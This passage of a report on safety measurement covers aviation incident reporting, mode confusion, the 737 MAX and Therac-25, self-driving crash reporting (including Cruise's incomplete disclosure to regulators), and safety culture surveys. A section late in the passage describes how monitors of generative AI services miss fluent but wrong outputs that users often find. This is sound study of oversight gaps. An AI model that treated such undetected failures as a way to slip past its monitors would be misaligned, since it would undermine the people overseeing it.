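The adjusted figures depend on which events count as similar, and Barnett admits that none of his choices was obviously correct. Between 1994 and 2007 there were 199 runway incursions in the most serious category, 297 in the next and 1,152 in the third. Only one killed all the passengers on a commercial plane. If the analyst assigns that crash to the most serious category alone, each incursion in that category scores about 0.005. If the analyst spreads it evenly over all three categories, each incursion scores about 0.0006. An incursion in the most serious category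 therefore adds about eight times as much to a year's estimated risk under the first choice as under the second.

The method also works poorly for types of event that have never killed anyone. No scheduled American airliner was in a midair collision between 1994 and 2008, although there were 65 critical near collisions. The historical average is therefore zero, but Barnett doubts that anyone seriously believes the risk is zero. A Jeffreys prior would give each near collision a 0.5/66 chance of becoming a collision, which adds up to about half a collision over the 15 years. But that half would come entirely from the prior, as it did for the machine's shutdown.

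### Paths that nobody has drawn

An analyst who adds up only the risks of known paths to an accident in effect gives unknown paths a probability of zero. The corrosion at Davis-Besse was one of these unknown paths. The NRC's answers to frequently asked questions describe it as unforeseen, and plant designers had not explicitly considered that boric acid might make the reactor lid fail.

NRC staff knew that the nozzles might be cracked, but they let the plant keep running until 16 February 2002 because they thought a serious break was very unlikely before then. The later analysis put the added risk from cracked nozzles at about 6 in a million for six weeks of operation. The cracks that workers found were consistent with the staff's assumptions, so the staff had judged the nozzles reasonably well. But they missed most of the danger, which came from the corroded lid. With the sump and pumps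 assumed normal, the lid was about 12 times as risky over a year as cracked nozzles alone.

Larger models help, but nobody can prove that a model is complete. Wheatley and colleagues describe the model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, which has more than 21,000 basic events and over 10,000 pages of documentation. They also cite an NRC report that the agency's models had missed 30 percent of American precursors between 2000 and 2010. The gap is probably larger for new technology. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, warn that the known causes of accidents can be a small fraction of all causes, especially in new systems.

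Incident reports are one of the best ways to find accident paths missing from a risk model. Once someone reports an event that was part of an unknown path, analysts can add that path to the model, as NRC did with the corroded lid. This works only if the reporting rules allow for unexpected events, so the National Academy of Engineering suggests that even systems with strict definitions accept reports of new and apparently serious events.

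The crude 3/n bound has the advantage of covering accidents from every cause, including ones nobody has thought of. The estimate of 2 in a million from the machine's near misses and tests covers only the path through the alarm and the shutdown. An unknown path could be a hundred times as likely, and 10,000 operations without an accident wouldn't rule it out.

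## What do operators' reports reveal about automation, and what do they miss?

Many accident paths missing from the risk models of automated systems begin with an operator who misunderstands what the automation is doing. Equipment logs are a poor way to detect these misunderstandings. If a pilot means to slow down but turns the heading knob instead of the speed knob, the log will show an ordinary change of heading, and only the pilot can explain that it was a mistake.

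A good narrative describes what the operator expected, what the displays showed and how the operator explained the difference. Reynard thought that accident investigators were generally good at establishing what had happened but worse at establishing why, and that the best way to find out was usually to ask the people involved. But a pilot who never found out why the aircraft turned can report the turn but not its cause.

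### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system behaves and what the operator's commands mean. Mode confusion happens when the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in or what that mode will do. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode in which "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent. Nobody could confirm this because both pilots had died.

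In 1989 the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots, and about 55 percent said the automation still surprised them after more than a year of flying the aircraft. Nadine Sarter and David Woods got similar answers in 1992 from Boeing 737 pilots at another airline, and asked them to describe the surprises. Later, Sarter and other colleagues tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots often failed to check the mode display after selecting a mode, or to notice when the mode changed automatically. They could hardly have reported these lapses, because people rarely know what they didn't look at.

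### The 2013 working group

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013) is the fullest official review of the subject. The group included Sarter and Woods, along with specialists from the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, a pilots' union and universities. Their report updated a 1996 FAA study that found pilots losing track of modes, partly because some modes changed without a direct command and the displays did not make the changes obvious.

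The group reviewed 734 ASRS reports, 26 accidents and 20 "major incidents", which were formally investigated events that fell short of an accident. It also had data from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers watched 9,155 ordinary flights from the cockpit. It interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

The observed flights provide a baseline. Observers recorded equipment malfunctions on about 20 percent of ordinary flights, while malfunctions were a factor in more than half of the major incidents but only 15 percent of the accidents. Pilots therefore deal with malfunctions often, and usually successfully. Most of the malfunctions on ordinary flights were presumably minor, though, so this doesn't mean malfunctions are harmless.

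The group credited automation with greatly improving safety, but also found that pilots sometimes relied on it too much. In over half of the accidents, investigators had described the pilots as out of the control loop, meaning not involved enough in flying the aircraft to take over when necessary. More than 60 percent of the accidents involved errors in manual flying. About 60 percent of the ASRS reports described a mistake in using the flight management computer, into which pilots enter their route. The group had searched for reports about automation, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many of all pilot errors involve the computer.

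Its figures for mode errors are inconsistent. According to the main text, investigators cited mode selection errors in 27 percent of the accidents, which would be seven of the 26, but according to an appendix they identified only two. They identified none in the major incidents. Pilots, however, described more than a dozen kinds of mode error in their ASRS reports, including selecting the heading mode instead of changing the airspeed. The working group suggested that investigators may not have had the data to detect such errors, which is a good reason to collect pilots' own accounts.

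To prevent confusion, some airlines had told pilots to call out every mode change, but the cockpit observers found that crews who did so still got confused. The crews who avoided confusion had worked out in advance what each mode would do.

ASRS reports also helped expose trouble with a new procedure. In nearly 60 percent of the reports in the sample, an aircraft strayed sideways from its route, and these reports peaked around the end of 2005. Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth had just introduced departures that relied on area navigation, in which the aircraft's computer follows a programmed path. The airports discontinued the departures to deal with the problem, and the number of reports fell at about the same time.

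### How error codes hide design faults

The working group complained that attempts to explain accidents and incidents still mostly sort them into "pilot error" and "controller error". Its own categories can also hide a design fault in this way. Some pilots entered a route correctly but didn't notice that the flight management computer then deleted waypoints from it. The group classed these events as programming errors, a category of pilot error, although it noted that the computer's logic was involved.

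The code "manual handling error" is similarly misleading. In the accidents, these errors tended to occur alongside poor training and automation whose behaviour may not have been clear to the pilots. A pilot who handles the aircraft badly just after the autopilot disconnects may need more practice or an autopilot that gives a clearer warning before it disconnects, but an airline that reads only the code will probably choose more practice.

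Reynard's finding that most ASRS reports involved human error therefore doesn't show how much of the trouble lay in the design. Analysts can better judge the design's role if they code both the mistake and the feature that made it easy, and then compare designs. If pilots of one aircraft type make the same slip ten times as often as pilots of another, the problem probably lies more in the equipment than in the pilots.

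### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was dangerously high. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and the manuals did not explain the system to pilots, according to BusinessLIVE's *Doomed Lion Air jet was not airworthy on penultimate flight, says report* (2018). On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people aboard.

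Pilots had been reporting problems with this aircraft for days. The Jakarta Post (2018) says investigators found at least six malfunctions on its flights since 26 October. The earlier reports were about faulty speed and altitude readings on the captain's display and warning lights for two trim systems (which adjust the tail to keep the aircraft balanced), rather than about MCAS. Engineers in Denpasar responded by replacing the angle-of-attack sensor, and FlightGlobal reports that the replacement was misaligned. The aircraft made only two flights with the new sensor, so only the crew of the first could have reported its effects before the crash.

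American pilots also complained to the ASRS about the MAX's nose dropping, but the complaints that newspapers publicised in 2019 were made after the Lion Air crash. They described the nose dropping after pilots engaged the autopilot, whereas MCAS worked only with the autopilot off.

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on just after take-off and stayed on for about 96 minutes, until landing. A message warned that the two pilots' airspeed readings disagreed. The captain worked out that his display was wrong and gave control to the first officer, who soon found the column too heavy to hold back because the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down.

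After this had happened three times, the captain treated it as a runaway stabilizer, a known fault in which the horizontal tail moves without a command from the pilots. He stopped the automatic trimming with two cutout switches. A few minutes later he restored the power, the nose-down trimming returned almost immediately, and he cut it off again for the rest of the flight. He continued to Jakarta because none of the three checklists he had used told him to land at the nearest suitable airport.

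Turning the power on and off was close to an experiment, and the result would have been very useful to the next crew. But the captain's entry in the maintenance log listed only three problems: disagreeing airspeed readings, disagreeing altitude readings, and a warning light for the system that adjusts how heavy the controls feel. FlightGlobal notes that he did not mention the stick shaker. He also left out the runaway stabilizer and the switches that had stopped it.

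The engineers in Jakarta worked from that entry. According to Aviation Safety Network, they flushed the modules that measure air pressure for the captain's speed and altitude readings. Australian Aviation adds that they cleaned an electrical connector on the computer that controls how heavy the elevator controls feel to the pilots. Both were sensible responses to the reported symptoms, but the misaligned sensor stayed in place.

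In a separate report to the airline, the captain came closer to describing the danger. He wrote that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction" and suspected that the difference in airspeed was the cause. Speed trim is an older 737 function that also moves the stabilizer automatically, so this was a reasonable guess for someone who had never heard of MCAS. Because people can blame a fault only on parts they know exist, a search of the airline's reports for "MCAS" would presumably have found nothing.

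Still, a report can be useful without naming the cause. After the crash, Lion Air told its pilots to give a "full comprehensive description" of technical problems (Newshub, 2018). If the captain's log entry had mentioned the stick shaker, the nose-down trimming and the cutout switches, the next crew would have known what to do, even if nobody on the ground understood why using the switches worked. It was Boeing's job to discover that the software depended on a single sensor.

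To the crew from Denpasar, one bad sensor looked like several separate faults, and Boeing had not expected the failure to be so confusing. According to KNKT, Boeing tested unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012 by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore did not face the stick shaker and disagreement warnings that came with the real failure. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and correct it. In 2016 it increased the maximum movement that MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but left the hazard rating unchanged.

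### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Users reported that something was badly wrong, but the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, didn't believe its machine could be responsible. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published a detailed reconstruction in 1993.

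After the first overdose, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver its electron beam without spreading it out to a safe intensity. The company replied that the machine could not. After a later overdose, in Yakima, Washington, the company told the hospital that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the patient's injury. It also said there had apparently been no similar cases, although it had already investigated a serious overdose in Ontario.

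In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake, quickly changed the setting to electrons and started the treatment. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. He had received about a hundred times the intended dose. The company's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction and suggested that he might have had an electric shock. Three weeks later the machine overdosed another patient at the same hospital. The hospital's physicist and the operator then reproduced the error together and found that it depended on how fast she edited the settings. The company's engineers had missed it because they typed more slowly.

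The operator's account was useful here because she could repeat her exact actions. But the company's confidence in its software had made earlier reports easy to dismiss. Its 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The company had in effect given a software fault a prior probability of almost zero, so even a patient's injury did not persuade it that the fault existed.

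### Silent failures

Operators report what surprises them, so automation that fails without surprising anyone produces few reports. Suppose two faults each occur 100 times a year, and operators report half of the cases they notice. The first fault sets off an alarm, so they notice it 90 times. The second produces a wrong but plausible number, so they notice it only twice. The first fault generates 45 reports and the second generates one, although the second may be more dangerous.

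An airline gave the working group an example of the second kind. One type of flight management computer could not correctly handle a simple instruction to reach a given altitude by a certain point during the cruise. Pilots could enter the instruction as usual, and it looked right at a glance, but the resulting guidance was wrong. In 2005, an airliner overran the runway at Chicago Midway after its pilots used a laptop to calculate their landing distance without fully understanding the laptop's assumptions. Pilots would have no reason to report such a misunderstanding before the aircraft failed to stop.

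The problem may be getting worse as more cockpit equipment calculates and presents information. An FAA advisory committee warned in a later recommendation that the complexity of these systems makes it harder for pilots to detect missing, delayed or degraded information. How well human overseers of AI systems catch errors also depends partly on how detectable the errors are, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026).

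A barrier can also hide a fault. The Therac-20, an earlier machine, contained one of the software errors that caused the Therac-25's overdoses. But it had separate hardware that blocked a dangerous beam, so the error only blew fuses. Nobody recognised those blown fuses as near misses until a physicist in Chicago investigated after the Texas accidents. By then the company had sold the Therac-25 without that hardware.

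### Rescues that nobody records

Successful human interventions are rarely recorded either. The working group found very few sources of data on what pilots do right. Even when a crew had prevented an accident, official investigations concentrated on what had gone wrong and rarely described how the crew had prevented it. Yet the cockpit observers found that only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had originally programmed it, so crews routinely adapt the plan.

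Accident records can make people look like the weak part of a system that depends on them. Suppose an automated system makes 1,000 dangerous errors a year, and its operators correct 999 of them. The records contain only the case in which an operator failed to intervene, which an investigator may well call human error. A manager who removed the operators to eliminate that error would get 1,000 accidents instead of one.

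The ASRS does a little better than most systems. Reynard explains that its analysts also code "recovery" factors, their judgement of why an event did not become an accident. But they can do this only for reported events, and a pilot who corrects a wrong altitude setting has little reason to report it. Observers on ordinary flights are better placed to count such corrections, though even they will miss those a pilot makes silently.

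When the working group compared its sources, it found no simple relationship between how often a type of error appeared in incidents and how often it appeared in accidents. It thought some accidents may have had no earlier incidents that pointed to them. Silent failures and unrecorded rescues are two likely reasons. Another is that there is more protection against some errors than others. For example, controllers watching radar can catch an aircraft that strays sideways.

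### Language models and aviation reports

Reading narratives takes experts' time, which language models could save. In 2023, Archana Tikayat Ray and colleagues tested ChatGPT on finding human-factors problems, such as fatigue or confusion, in ASRS narratives. Its answers matched the safety analysts' codes 61 percent of the time, and it attributed problems to human factors less readily than they did. Today's models are much more capable, so that figure is probably a poor guide to their performance. Agreement with analysts is also an imperfect test, because a model that copies them will repeat any mistakes they make, such as coding a design fault as pilot error.

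Other researchers use models to extend the reports. For *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) built a tool that takes an outcome, such as damage to the aircraft, and generates a scenario in which it might happen. It lists contributing factors, writes a narrative, and retrieves the most similar real reports for an analyst to check.

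The tool made mistakes, such as leaving out required fields or using values the database does not allow. Putting example reports in the prompt raised the share of valid scenarios by about 52 percent on average, but simple extra training on ASRS reports lowered it. In a second version, a separate search algorithm chose the factors and the language model wrote only the narrative. This eliminated invalid factors and made the realism of the narratives more consistent, reducing the standard deviation of their scores from 0.12 to 0.02.

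"Realism" here means resemblance to real ASRS reports that the researchers had held back for testing. This is a reasonable check against nonsense, but it also favors scenarios that resemble what people already report. Even in real records, the narrative may not match the codes. In the paper's example, the codes are for a failed flight control computer during a climb, but the narrative describes a problem with the wing slats on the way in to land.

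The second version's search algorithm also gives each scenario a plausibility score, based on how many combinations of its factors have appeared with the same outcome before. The score is not a probability, because a combination counts the same whether it appeared once or a thousand times. Mascia and colleagues warn that the tool does not predict how likely an event is. They use "novel" to describe a scenario that combines known factors in a new way, not one that involves a previously unknown type of failure. Reports from before October 2018 could have helped such a tool combine a bad sensor with a stall warning and a distracted crew, but they would not have given it any information about MCAS.

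## Can automatic recording replace human reports?

When a machine records everything, nobody has to decide whether to report. Airlines have relied on this for decades in flight-data monitoring. A recorder on the aircraft stores measurements such as airspeed, altitude, engine power and control positions throughout every flight. Afterwards, the airline's software flags each exceedance, meaning an occasion when a measurement crossed a preset threshold. A typical rule flags any aircraft that descends faster than 1,000 feet per minute shortly before landing.

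The recorder also captures uneventful flights, so it provides the total needed to calculate a rate, which voluntary reports lack. Suppose an airline's software flags 40 fast descents in 20,000 landings one year and 45 in 30,000 the next. The rate has fallen from 2 to 1.5 per thousand landings, even though the count has risen. The software applies the same rule to every flight, so the airline can trust this comparison unless someone changes the threshold.

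The software finds only the kinds of events that someone thought to define. An aircraft that descends smoothly to 1,800 feet too far from Dulles breaks no limit on speed or sink rate, so the software would flag it only if someone had written a rule that compared its altitude with the chart. Some analysts also use statistical methods to find unusual flights without preset thresholds. These methods help detect rare oddities, but they will miss a dangerous habit that most crews share because it won't look unusual.

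A flight recorder can't show whether the crew misunderstood which mode the automation was in. Many airlines therefore appoint a "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, who alone can identify the crew of a flagged flight and ask them what happened.

### What US regulators count

Self-driving vehicles are a better test of automatic recording, because they carry cameras and other sensors that record their surroundings, and many have no driver who could write a report. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

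The order covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require the human driver to stay engaged throughout. A crash counts if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting because the system switched itself off just before impact. This includes someone else's collision if the vehicle's driving allegedly contributed to it, even if the vehicle touched nothing.

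| Type of crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, nothing worse | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Smaller damage, where the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | Monthly report | No report |
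| Smaller damage, where another vehicle hit it | No report | No report |

The 2025 version relaxed several requirements. It dropped a one-day deadline for the most serious crashes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). According to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), a company no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported. The $1,000 threshold and the exemption for towed Level 2 vehicles were also new. An analyst who compares totals from before and after June 2025 will therefore see fewer minor crashes even if the vehicles are no safer.

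The capture rate under the order can also differ between companies. A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it from any source, including a news story or a complaint. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will get notice of many crashes that one without this data never hears about. Ranking Level 2 systems by their reported crashes could therefore penalise the company with the best data. NHTSA also found that companies had mislabelled some Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa.

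The order requires companies to report crashes, but its biggest gaps are near misses and mileage, which they don't have to report. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, points out the mileage gap in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

### Disengagements

California did collect mileage, along with a measure that resembled a count of near misses. From 2014, companies testing self-driving vehicles there had to report disengagements. The California Code of Regulations defined these as occasions when the autonomous mode was deactivated because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Companies reported more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test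 Miles* (2026).

People ranked the companies by miles per disengagement, although the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned that it had not designed the figures for such comparisons. The rate depends partly on when a company tells its drivers to take over. Suppose two companies' vehicles each make one dangerous mistake every 20,000 miles. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so every 1,000 miles. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are sure they need to, and they take over every 10,000 miles. The second company appears ten times better, although its vehicles are no safer and its drivers are taking more risk. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will also look better than one that tests downtown.

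Disengagement reports depend partly on human judgment. The vehicle records when a takeover happens, but a person decides whether to take over, and the company decides whether safety required it. The reports also left out commercial service under a deployment permit, so they covered a smaller share of a company's driving as its vehicles moved from testing to ordinary use.

The DMV has now abandoned the measure. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it explains that the reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The replacement rules, which it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require several kinds of data instead. During testing, companies must report these every month:

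- miles driven in autonomous mode;
- system failures that made a test driver take over;
- driverless vehicles that got stuck and needed a person to move them;
- hard braking, where the vehicle slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

Once vehicles are in commercial service, the California DMV requires companies to report miles, failures and stuck vehicles every quarter, but not hard braking. Companies must also send the DMV their full federal crash reports.

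The hard-braking rule is much like an airline's threshold for a fast descent, with the same strengths and weaknesses. It doesn't depend on how cautious drivers are about reporting, and every company has to use the same numbers. But it excludes streets with limits below 35 miles per hour, where there are many pedestrians. It also fails to capture the worst kind of near miss, in which a vehicle passes a foot from a cyclist without braking because it never detected them.

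The new definition of a system failure may also be too narrow. The DMV defines it as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. A company could argue that software had not malfunctioned when it selected a bad manoeuvre with high confidence. Boeing's MCAS responded to the sensor reading it received roughly as its designers had specified.

### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

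Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that other operators of highly automated vehicles publish little or no mileage data.

A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. The researchers compared crashes from Waymo's federal reports with a human benchmark built from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched to the same areas and types of road. The largest difference was in intersection crashes between vehicles, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury than the benchmark (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists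 were also significantly rarer, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common.

Waymo has to report minor crashes that human drivers often settle between themselves, so the raw figures include a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers'. NHTSA estimates that police don't record 32 percent of injury crashes, so the researchers corrected for this by dividing the police figure for those crashes by 0.68.

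This correction favours Waymo, but the result doesn't depend on it. An earlier paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, covered 7.1 million miles and put Waymo's rate at 0.41 injury crashes per million miles and the human rate at 2.80. Removing a 32 percent correction would lower the human rate to about 1.9, and Waymo's would still be nearly 80 percent lower.

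Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police or federal crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, Waymo still had 86 and 90 percent fewer.

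More recent figures from Waymo itself, reported by EVwire, cover more than 220 million miles to March 2026. Waymo had 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than the human benchmark, a difference of 45 crashes. That implies about 48 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. With so few actual crashes, and allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 82 to 99 percent.

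Waymo had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, but deaths are too rare for even that much driving to give a precise fatality rate. If there had been no fatal crashes over that distance, the 3/n bound would show only that the rate of fatal crashes was below about one per 90 million miles. American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles.

These results are strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers in the places where they operate, but they don't establish that driverless cars in general are safer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files under the federal order, but it has no mileage data, so it can compare only the mix of crash types. A company whose cars crashed twice as often per mile as human drivers in every category would have the same mix as human drivers.

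Incident rates can also mislead when the incidents and the mileage come from different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated a rate of 1.67 self-driving incidents per million miles, using incidents from a public database and 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California. The incidents came from several jurisdictions, not just California, which pushes the rate up. The monthly count was roughly flat while the rate drifted down, though neither trend was statistically significant.

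### What Cruise recorded and what it told regulators

All these figures depend on companies reporting what their vehicles record. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Engineers later found that its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact.

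The taxi's cameras recorded the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators the next day. In those meetings, Cruise staff played or tried to play the video over a poor internet connection. They expected regulators to see the dragging in the video, so they did not mention it. The DMV said it had not seen that part of the video and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its initial written crash reports to NHTSA.

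The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

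Cruise did report the crash, so an analyst calculating its crash rate would have counted the event correctly. Regulators lacked the part that exposed a software fault that could have injured someone else. But the recording allowed them to establish the truth. If the only evidence had been an employee's account, Cruise's version would have been much harder to disprove.

Current rules only partly address this. The California DMV now requires test vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and companies must keep it for three years. That minimum would not cover the Cruise taxi dragging the woman, which happened after the collision. The DMV can demand additional footage, but it has to know there is something to ask for. At the federal level, companies may ask NHTSA to keep parts of a crash narrative confidential, so outside researchers may be unable to see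 the most informative part of a report even when the regulator has it.

### Failures that monitors miss

Cruise's cameras at least recorded the failure. A language model can give a wrong answer without triggering any alarm, because the software has run without an error.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, measured how often people rather than monitors find such problems. They collected hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, and the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services, using the company's internal incident database. The database covers services such as the one that gives customers access to OpenAI's GPT models. For a smaller set of severe incidents with detailed explanations of the cause, two researchers independently categorized the symptoms, causes and fixes.

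| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents from people | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |

The monitors missed some of the problems they were meant to detect, and they also measured the wrong things. One raised an alarm if more than 4 percent of requests failed within an hour. That works well when a server stops responding, but it counts a request as successful even if the response is fluent nonsense. In 14.5 percent of the severe incidents, the service ran without errors but the output was bad or the filter for harmful content malfunctioned. Chen and colleagues note that users often discovered these problems.

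Immaturity explains some of the gap. Nearly 46 percent of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of service. The data come from one company and end in early 2024, so the share could easily be different now. Better monitors would presumably reduce it, perhaps by using a second model to check the answers.

The 38.3 percent figure is the share of known incidents that people reported, not the share of all incidents that monitors missed. Suppose a service has 1,000 incidents, of which monitors catch 300 and people report another 186. People account for 38 percent of the 486 known incidents, but monitors missed 70 percent of the total. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the most consequential AI failures look plausible enough for users to accept them as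 normal. They offer no new data on how common such failures are, but if they are right, the incidents that neither people nor monitors catch may be the most important ones.

Relying on people has drawbacks. Engineers resolved incidents more slowly when a person had reported them, partly because monitor alarms often link to instructions for fixing the problem. Teams also passed 14.3 percent of human-reported incidents to another team, compared with about 9 percent of those reported by monitors. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) conclude from the Microsoft figures that automatic detection is necessary but not sufficient. They add that no widely adopted system collects near misses involving AI, so a user who notices a bad answer in time usually has nowhere to send a report that other companies could learn from.

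### Using both

Recordings and reports work best in sequence. Analysts learn of a new kind of event from a report, then search the recordings for other cases. Suppose an airline today received a report like the one United's crew filed after descending too early at Dulles. Its analysts could write a rule to detect that kind of descent and run it on a year of stored flights. If they found 12 early descents in 5,000 approaches, they would know the rate was about 2.4 per thousand, whereas from reports alone they would have known of only one case.

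The search would also measure the capture rate, which is the share of events that crews reported. One report for 12 events is a rate of about 8 percent. The airline could use that figure, cautiously because the numbers are so small, to interpret reports of similar mistakes that leave no trace in the recordings. The search is much cheaper than the audits of medical records that American inspectors used in hospitals, because it is done by software.

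Then someone would have to talk to the other 11 crews, because all 12 flights could look identical in the recordings even if the crews had made different mistakes. If they had all misread the same phrase in the clearance, the airline would need to get the phrase changed. If some had misread the chart and others had set the wrong altitude, it would need several fixes.

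## Does a measured safety culture predict safety?

Managers also assess safety culture, hoping to find problems before they cause incidents. That hope is reasonable only if organisations with better scores later have fewer accidents.

### How assessors measure culture

The usual tool for measuring safety culture is a climate survey, in which staff rate how strongly they agree with each statement on a list. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), a study of American nuclear plants, used 60 statements and a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). One statement was "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Another was about whether people were afraid to tell their supervisor about a mistake. A plant's score was the average of its employees' answers.

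Surveys are inexpensive and can reveal fear or distrust that equipment logs don't record. But they can't reveal a danger that staff don't know about, and an average can hide a weak unit. If a plant has ten departments of equal size, and nine score 6 while one scores 3, the plant's average is 5.7, slightly above the industry average of 5.61 that Morrow and colleagues found. The paper's figures imply that the plant where people worked accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in their answers, so differences within plants were much larger than differences between them.

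Interviews help explain a low survey score. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, a six-year study of American organisations that do nuclear work, combined a survey with individual interviews of managers and focus groups of workers. An interviewer can ask why people distrust a manager, but reaches fewer people than a survey does, and workers in focus groups may hold back in front of colleagues. Observers can check whether a technician follows the procedure, though people tend to be more careful when watched.

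Regulators also review safety culture. An NRC inspector who finds a lapse at a nuclear plant, such as maintenance without an approved work order, can tag it with an underlying weakness, such as poor control of work. If four findings within 12 months have the same tag, the NRC considers whether the plant is doing enough about that weakness. This method probably detects careless work better than fear of speaking up. At the end of both 2010 and 2011, the NRC had no outstanding concern from this process about workers' freedom to speak up at any site, although people at one site had made 66 complaints to the agency in 2010.

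The Care Quality Commission, in its *Learning culture* standard, expects care providers in England to listen to safety concerns and investigate events thoroughly. A reviewer can check whether an investigation took place, but would struggle to find out that a nurse had kept quiet about a concern. Reviewers from other hospitals or plants understand the work better than most outsiders, but may be reluctant to criticise people who could later review them.

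### Climate and injuries

The main evidence that higher safety-climate scores are associated with fewer injuries comes from two meta-analyses, which pool many earlier studies. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found a correlation of −0.39 between a group's climate and its accidents and injuries, based on 13 results covering 421 groups. For individuals' own perceptions of climate, the correlation was only −0.14, based on 27 results covering 27,639 people. Group averages cancel out some of the differences in how individuals answer, and injuries are so rare that one person's record depends mostly on luck.

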